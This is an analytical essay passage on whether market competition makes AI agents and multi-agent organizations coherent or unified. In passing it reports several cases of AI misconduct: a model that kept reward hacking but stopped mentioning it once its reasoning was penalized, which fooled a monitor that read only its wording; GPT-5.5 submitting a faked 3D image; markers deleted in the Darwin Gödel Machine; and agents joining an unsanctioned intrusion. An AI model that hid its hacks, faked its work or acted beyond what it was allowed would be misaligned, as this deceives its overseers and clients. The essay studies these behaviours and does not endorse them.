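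According to figures from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those signs are a fair count of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent hacks had risen from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the model's wording would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

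The penalty seems to have caused the change in wording, because the model kept mentioning hacks about as often in a comparable run where its reasoning was hidden from the scoring. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as a reason Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. The episode also suggests that choosing models whose reasoning reads as consistent is a risky way to select for coherence, since the writing may be the easiest thing for training to change.

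### The case that whole projects reward persistence

All these proxies score short pieces of work. Customers increasingly pay for finished projects, and there the argument for selection is much stronger.

Suppose one agent makes a mistake it can't recover from in 1 percent of its working hours, and another does so in 3 percent. On one-hour jobs they succeed 99 and 97 percent of the time, so the second agent has a disadvantage of only 2 percent. On forty-hour jobs they succeed 67 and 30 percent of the time. If agents gain customers in proportion to the jobs they finish, the second agent's disadvantage is now 56 percent. Even with only ten independent lineages, five of each kind, the steadier kind would take over about 98 percent of the time. If the less steady kind had a disadvantage of only 5 percent, the steadier kind would take over 56 percent of the time.

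Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors were most scattered on long tasks, so this kind of competition should have plenty of variation to act on. A long project is also harder to fake than a short answer, because an agent that keeps reversing its own decisions will usually have nothing to deliver, however appealing its messages are.

Tests have moved in the same direction. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as building designs, animations and data analyses. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Human reviewers compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives the leading scores up to July 2026. The last figure in the table comes from Anthropic's announcement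 of Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

| Date | Agent or model | Projects a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Agents now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If the length of these tasks keeps doubling every 5.5 months, it will grow about 4.5-fold in a year. Montti (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 "Feels Next Level"* that Fable 5 improved most on coding and analysis that require sustained effort.

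These gains are too large to dismiss as test preparation, but persistence is only one possible reason for them. If persistence were the main obstacle, projects that take people longer should be harder for AI. That pattern holds in programming, but 新智元 reports that it doesn't hold on the Remote Labor Index. An agent may fail a three-hour animation because it can't judge movement, and finish a thirty-hour data analysis because each step is easy. Better skills would then raise the score even if persistence stayed the same.

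Some of the improvement also came from outside the models. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the client's instructions, and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 had up to $150 to spend on each project, while the others had $50. Because the reviewing agent keeps the work on course, some of the system's persistence comes from software that a rival can copy without copying the model.

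Whole projects are expensive to judge, which tempts evaluators to go back to a proxy. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI reviewers, the reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. The AI reviewers still ranked the systems in roughly the right order, and selection depends on that order. But the order could change if developers began training their agents to satisfy such reviewers.

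High scores on general tests don't guarantee good results on whole jobs, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two models that ranked highest on its own capabilities index. So customers who buy based on general scores may still favor different systems from customers who buy based on finished work.

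### One project or all of them

An agent might design a kitchen for one client on Monday and edit a podcast for another on Tuesday. To finish the kitchen, it has to remember where the sink is, keep to the budget, and drop any idea that conflicts with the plan. The Remote Labor Index and measures of task length reward this kind of coherence, which is coherence within an assigned task. The client supplies the goal, and it ends when the client accepts the design.

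A stable goal across tasks would have to show up in both jobs. For instance, the agent might steer both clients toward products from the same company. But reviewers judge each project separately, so an agent with a lasting goal of its own would get the same score as an agent with none, as long as both delivered good work. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent is therefore evidence, at least in part, that developers are getting better at producing coherence within tasks. It doesn't show whether their agents have goals that persist from one task to the next.

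Researchers could look for such a goal by hiding the same choice in fifty unrelated projects. Each project might offer the agent a chance to save time by using a paid service. Neither option would affect the client's verdict, so competition wouldn't directly select for either one. If the agent favored the same company in animations, spreadsheets and floor plans, and took extra steps to do so, that would suggest a goal that outlasts the task.

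Getting a high score is the one goal that competition over scores could reward in every task. A habit of looking for what the evaluator checks would help an agent in kitchen, podcast and ledger tasks. The faked 3D image and the deleted markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine are consistent with such a habit, but each is a single case, and a model can learn many separate tricks without having a general aim. A better test would be to change how a familiar task is scored and tell the agent about the change. An agent that pursued high scores would look for new shortcuts, while one that had only learned tricks would keep using the old ones after they stopped raising its score.

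## Whether competition would make organizations of AI agents act as one

An agent that designs kitchens may be one of several hundred that a company runs, and the client pays for their joint work. If one agent orders oak cupboards and another cancels them to save money, the client gets no cupboards, even if each agent is consistent on its own. Competition may therefore act on whole organizations of agents, and it could favor those that *act as one*, meaning that their members' actions fit together as well as a single coherent agent's would. This is the unit premise, which Waltz's critics thought he neglected by overlooking the politicians who compete inside each state.

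### Selection within and between groups

In *multilevel selection*, members of a group compete with each other while their group competes with other groups. For example, two offices, North and South, might each run 100 software agents. Some agents are cooperators, which write notes that help everyone in their office. The rest are free riders, which use the notes but don't write any. On average, a free rider leaves one copy of itself plus extra copies equal to the cooperators' share of its office. A cooperator in the same office leaves 0.2 fewer copies because it writes notes.

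| | North | South | Both offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Copies per cooperator | 1.6 | 1.0 | |
| Copies per free rider | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| Cooperators one generation later | 128 of 164 (78.0%) | 20 of 116 (17.2%) | 148 of 280 (52.9%) |

Free riders do better in both offices, so the cooperators' share falls in each. Yet their overall share rises from 50 to 52.9 percent, because North has more cooperators and grows faster. If writing notes reduces an agent's copies by 0.4 instead, the free riders' advantage outweighs North's faster growth, and the cooperators' overall share falls to 49.2 percent.

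The break-even cost depends on how much of the variation lies between the offices. Each office's share of cooperators is 30 percentage points from the average, so the variance between offices is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance among all 200 agents is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The overall share of cooperators rises if the cost is below 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

This gain is temporary if the offices stay as they are, because free riders keep outgrowing cooperators in each office and eventually take over both. Cooperation lasts only if new groups keep forming and differ from each other.

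Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes an experiment with sixty small communities of bacteria. Each started as an even mix of red and green cells, which together looked yellow. The green cells grew faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters chose 30 communities and started two new ones from each. When they chose at random, green cells had taken over after 35 rounds, but when they chose the communities closest to yellow, both colors survived.

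The experimenters, not the bacteria, organized this competition between communities. They kept the communities apart, chose which ones would have successors, and copied them. Rainey calls such outside support *scaffolding*. The owner of a thousand AI agents is in much the same position as the experimenters, and can favor whole teams even if the agents have no tendency to form them.

### What identical copies still disagree about

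Copying an agent exactly can remove the variation within a group. If all of North's agents are copies of one cooperator and all of South's are copies of one free rider, the only variation is between the offices. Cooperation then spreads at any cost below 1. At a cost of 0.4, the cooperators' share rises from 50 to 61.5 percent in one generation, whereas it fell when both offices were mixed.

Copies with the same weights can still work against each other. A purchasing agent told to cut costs and a quality agent told to reject cheap parts could repeatedly reverse each other's orders. Copies can also act at odds because they have different memories. If a customer cancels a job and only one agent records it, the others will carry on with the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that after ten interactions, agents' beliefs about their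 shared situation overlapped by only 34 percent.

Some of these conflicts don't involve any mistakes. The purchasing and quality agents could both be excellent at their jobs and still conflict. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes unreliable agents from agents that "fail competently", which pursue their own goals skillfully and create a problem for the whole system.

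Conflicts like this differ from free riding in the two offices, because an agent that wins a dispute usually doesn't get copied for it. The owner decides how many purchasing agents to run. Selection inside the organization begins only if an agent's success there affects how often it is copied. Suppose the software that assigns work starts more copies of whichever agent reports the most finished tasks. Prompts that lead agents to take credit for others' work would then spread, even though the organization finished no more work. The owner could prevent this by rewarding whole teams for finished projects, as the experimenters rewarded whole communities for being yellow.

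### Shulman's superorganisms

A *whole brain emulation* would be a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition among emulations would favor *superorganisms*, groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for shared aims. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

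The argument starts from the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. A company could save an emulation in its most productive state, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy afterward. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best ones and delete the others. Copies that cared about their own survival would resist, so a company whose copies accepted deletion could get far more work out of the same computers.

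Deletion would also keep the copies' values the same. The company could test a saved emulation's loyalty exhaustively and replace each working copy before experience changed its values. It could then staff a whole bureaucracy or army with copies that wanted the same things.

Competition would let superorganisms use these advantages to displace ordinary emulations. Because emulations are cheap to copy, their numbers would grow until wages barely covered the cost of running them. Suppose a computer costs $10 a day to rent and an ordinary emulation earns $10. If a superorganism's copies earn $12, it can offer $11 for the computer, which the ordinary emulation can't afford. Shulman thought a country that banned superorganisms would fall behind countries that allowed them, so only a world authority strong enough to control this evolution (a *singleton*) could prevent superorganisms from becoming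 dominant.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that shared values become harder to maintain as groups grow. Families and firms usually have more in common than nations do. Even agents that want exactly the same thing may coordinate badly. Copies that specialize in different jobs may be impossible to merge, and a company that keeps returning to one saved version loses what the specialists have learned. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before it starts to end when it can no longer pay for its computer.

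Companies already stop copies of AI agents without the copies' consent, routinely doing so when conversations end. Being able to stop copies this way was supposed to give superorganisms their advantage, but every developer can do it, so it doesn't give any of them an advantage over the others. Shulman's argument about productivity therefore gives little reason to expect further selection for unity among current AI systems.

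His point about stable values is more relevant, because agents that work for weeks may drift away from what their owner wants. A fresh copy has the original weights but doesn't remember the project. Written notes can preserve that memory, but they can also preserve whatever caused the drift. Notes also partly answer Hanson's objection about merging. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that agents can share long-term memory in a way that has no exact equivalent in human organizations. A company can pool what its specialist agents have written down, but it can't as easily pool the skills it has trained into their separate weights.

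### When a group becomes an individual

Biologists have a stricter standard for when a group becomes one unit. In a *major transition in individuality*, formerly independent things become parts of a larger unit and share its reproductive fate. Single cells gave rise to animals this way, and solitary insects to colonies such as beehives. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes *fraternal* transitions, which join relatives, from *egalitarian* ones, which join unrelated partners. Copies of one model merging into a unit would be a fraternal transition, while a merger of different models, or of people and AI, would be egalitarian.

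Working closely together isn't enough for a transition. The groups must differ, produce new groups, and pass on their characteristics. Rainey argues that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in this sense. When a good restaurant drives a bad one out of business, the town may have only one restaurant left, not two good ones. (A chain that opens similar branches comes closer.)

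AI could make businesses easier to reproduce. Rainey imagines portable AI systems that contain a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy such a system to a new place and hire people to work with it, and the new business would resemble the old one. Competition could then favor the systems that produced the most successful descendants. Rainey expects that companies would come to choose and train employees partly for their willingness to follow the AI's routines.

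People might not stay in charge of such a combination. The cells of plants and animals began as a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate, even though they created AI.

Parts of an organization can also start to spread without the rest of it. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancers have evolved that spread from one animal to another and no longer depend on the animal they began in. Similarly, if an agent's prompt proved useful elsewhere, people might copy it without copying the rest of its organization. Competition would then favor the prompt whether or not it helped the original organization.

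Rainey says that these ideas about humans and AI are speculative, and describes current AI systems as persisting through retraining without reproducing independently. That description fits the systems that companies replace and update. The conditions for a transition are still useful for identifying what a large team of agents lacks. Ten thousand cooperating agents are not a unit of selection in this sense unless such teams have successors that inherit their organization.

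### Consistent members, inconsistent groups

An organization's decisions may be incoherent even if every agent in it is coherent. Suppose three agents vote on whether to release a software update. They agree to release it only if it is safe and customers want it.

| Agent | Is it safe? | Do customers want it? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sales | Yes | No | No |
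| Security | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent's answers are consistent with the rule. But most agents think the update is safe, most think customers want it, and most think the company shouldn't release it.

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that better voting rules can't fully solve this problem. No rule always gives complete and consistent answers if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions, counts all members equally, and treats every question the same way. An organization has to give up one of these conditions. If it votes only on safety and demand, it will release the update against the wishes of two of its three agents. If it lets the engineering agent decide everything, its decisions will be consistent, but it will ignore what the other two know.

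Majority votes can also produce circular preferences. If one agent ranks train above bus above car, another ranks bus above car above train, and a third ranks car above train above bus, the majority prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the car, and the car to the train. The dealer who took the commuter's money could take this committee's money in the same way, even though no member alone would accept the whole series of trades.

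Identical copies with identical information would agree, apart from random errors, so these conflicts would disappear. But voting is most useful when the voters know different things. So even if competition made each agent perfectly coherent, the group would still face these conflicts, and whoever designs the organization would decide how to handle them.

### Teams that fail after they agree

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records of work by teams of AI agents built with seven popular software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. About 44 percent of failures came from the system's design, 32 percent from agents working at cross-purposes, and 24 percent from inadequate checking. Some agents withheld information that others needed or ignored what others told them.

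Most of those teams used models that are now old, and better models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), argue that better models alone won't be enough, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly structured organization. The three voting agents are a simple example.

Kim and colleagues tested when a team of agents does better than a single agent. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with models from 2025. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the teams and single agents completed in three of the six areas, and the average number of turns they took.

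| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Crafting game | Software repair | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 7.2 |
| Team without contact | about 55 | 17.0 | 44.4 | 11.4 |
| Team of equals in discussion | 60.9 | 33.2 | 49.4 | 26.1 |
| Team under a coordinator | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.6 | 27.7 |
| Coordinator and direct contact | 60.4 | 34.6 | 51.1 | 44.3 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One could read the news and regulations while another searched company filings and a third assessed the business's operations. The crafting game, by contrast, required steps in a fixed order. In one case, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone and built it. A coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

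Across all six areas, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, but this average combines very large gains and losses. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents generally stop helping once a single agent can do more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Their statistical model accounts for only 37 percent of the variation in performance, so this threshold is only a rough guide. The fixed budget also matters, because a company might pay for ten times as much computing if it helped solve a valuable problem.

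Some teams of agents were more consistent than single agents. With a coordinator, the rate of logical contradictions fell to 9.1 percent, from a baseline of 12.3 to 18.7 percent. But these teams didn't complete more tasks overall than single agents did, so a company that chose an arrangement by its results wouldn't necessarily choose the one with the fewest contradictions.

Agreement among agents can also contribute to their failures. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 debates in which teams of agents ended up with a wrong answer with 500 that ended with a right one. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 percent of both groups. But the agents agreed too early in 71 percent of the failed debates and 20 percent of the successful ones, and they stuck to a mistaken view of the problem in 60 percent of the failed debates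 and 8 percent of the successful ones.

In the failed debates, teams of copies of one model had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from mistakes. Copies may understand each other easily but also miss the same things, so a team of them can act as one and still be wrong. Increasing team size from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models, some quite small, and a debate about an exam question is much simpler than running a business. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat agreement as a measure of how well an organization works.

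Larger teams also cost more. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents to software teams at first reduced the tokens each agent used, but further additions helped less and less while total use kept rising. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams for much less money. Companies that compete on price would have good reason to drop such teams, however well their members cooperated.

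### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest success of a team of agents came in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as described in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. The agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it.

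The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached it about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into a form a computer could check. Work on the problem involved 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had worked throughout, each would have sent one about every 20 minutes.

OpenAI's staff chose the problem, divided the agents into groups, and asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta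 Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents.

These agents had a common purpose because people assigned them one. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they shared a goal before the staff gave them the problem, or that they would have kept pursuing it afterward. The organization also kept groups apart so that they would explore different approaches, then combined what they had found.

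Lo and Zhao compare the search to evolution, because the agents produced many variations, kept the promising ones and passed on useful information. The comparison fairly describes how the ideas developed, but the competition was among approaches to a proof, not among organizations of agents, and the proof isn't evidence that the most united organization drove out its rivals.

Competition between companies did play a part. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It later learned that the rumors were about work by an Anthropic employee and a university mathematician on a related problem. Rivalry can therefore explain why a company assembles thousands of agents in a hurry without explaining why the agents then work together.

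Agents can also act together without such an assignment. Lo and Zhao report, for example, that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an unsanctioned intrusion in July 2026. Agents with similar training may respond the same way to the same opportunity, and messages between them can spread a plan quickly. Neither mechanism requires past competition between groups.

### Design now, and perhaps selection later

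Design by owners explains the unity seen so far better than competition does. Owners give agents the same weights, a common task, ways to communicate and often a coordinator, and they can change any of these quickly. None of the team studies described here copied the successful teams and removed the rest over many generations. Competition between companies also improves teams slowly, since investors can keep a badly organized company going for years.

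Selection between organizations could become more important if companies began to sell complete teams of AI agents. A business might download an accounting department, for example, with prompts, roles, shared notes and rules for settling disagreements. Thousands of businesses might install the versions that worked best, and developers would build new versions from those. The teams would then vary, reproduce and pass on their organization. People would still do the selecting, but they would choose between whole teams.

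Researchers could test for this by copying several such teams into similar businesses. They would measure how often each team's members reversed each other's work, then check whether the differences between teams persisted in their copies. If they did, and businesses kept choosing the teams with fewer reversals, competition would be making organizations of agents more united. The researchers would have to compare teams whose agents were equally capable, because businesses might otherwise be choosing teams for their capability and getting fewer reversals as a side effect.

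Even then, competition might reduce the number of agents instead of uniting them. A business whose work resembles Kim and colleagues' crafting game should do better with one agent. In financial analysis, a team whose members had no contact still did much better than a single agent, so close coordination has less to add. The pressure to act as one should be greatest on projects that are too large for one agent and have parts that depend on each other. In aircraft design, for example, a change to the wing can affect the engines, fuel tanks and landing gear.
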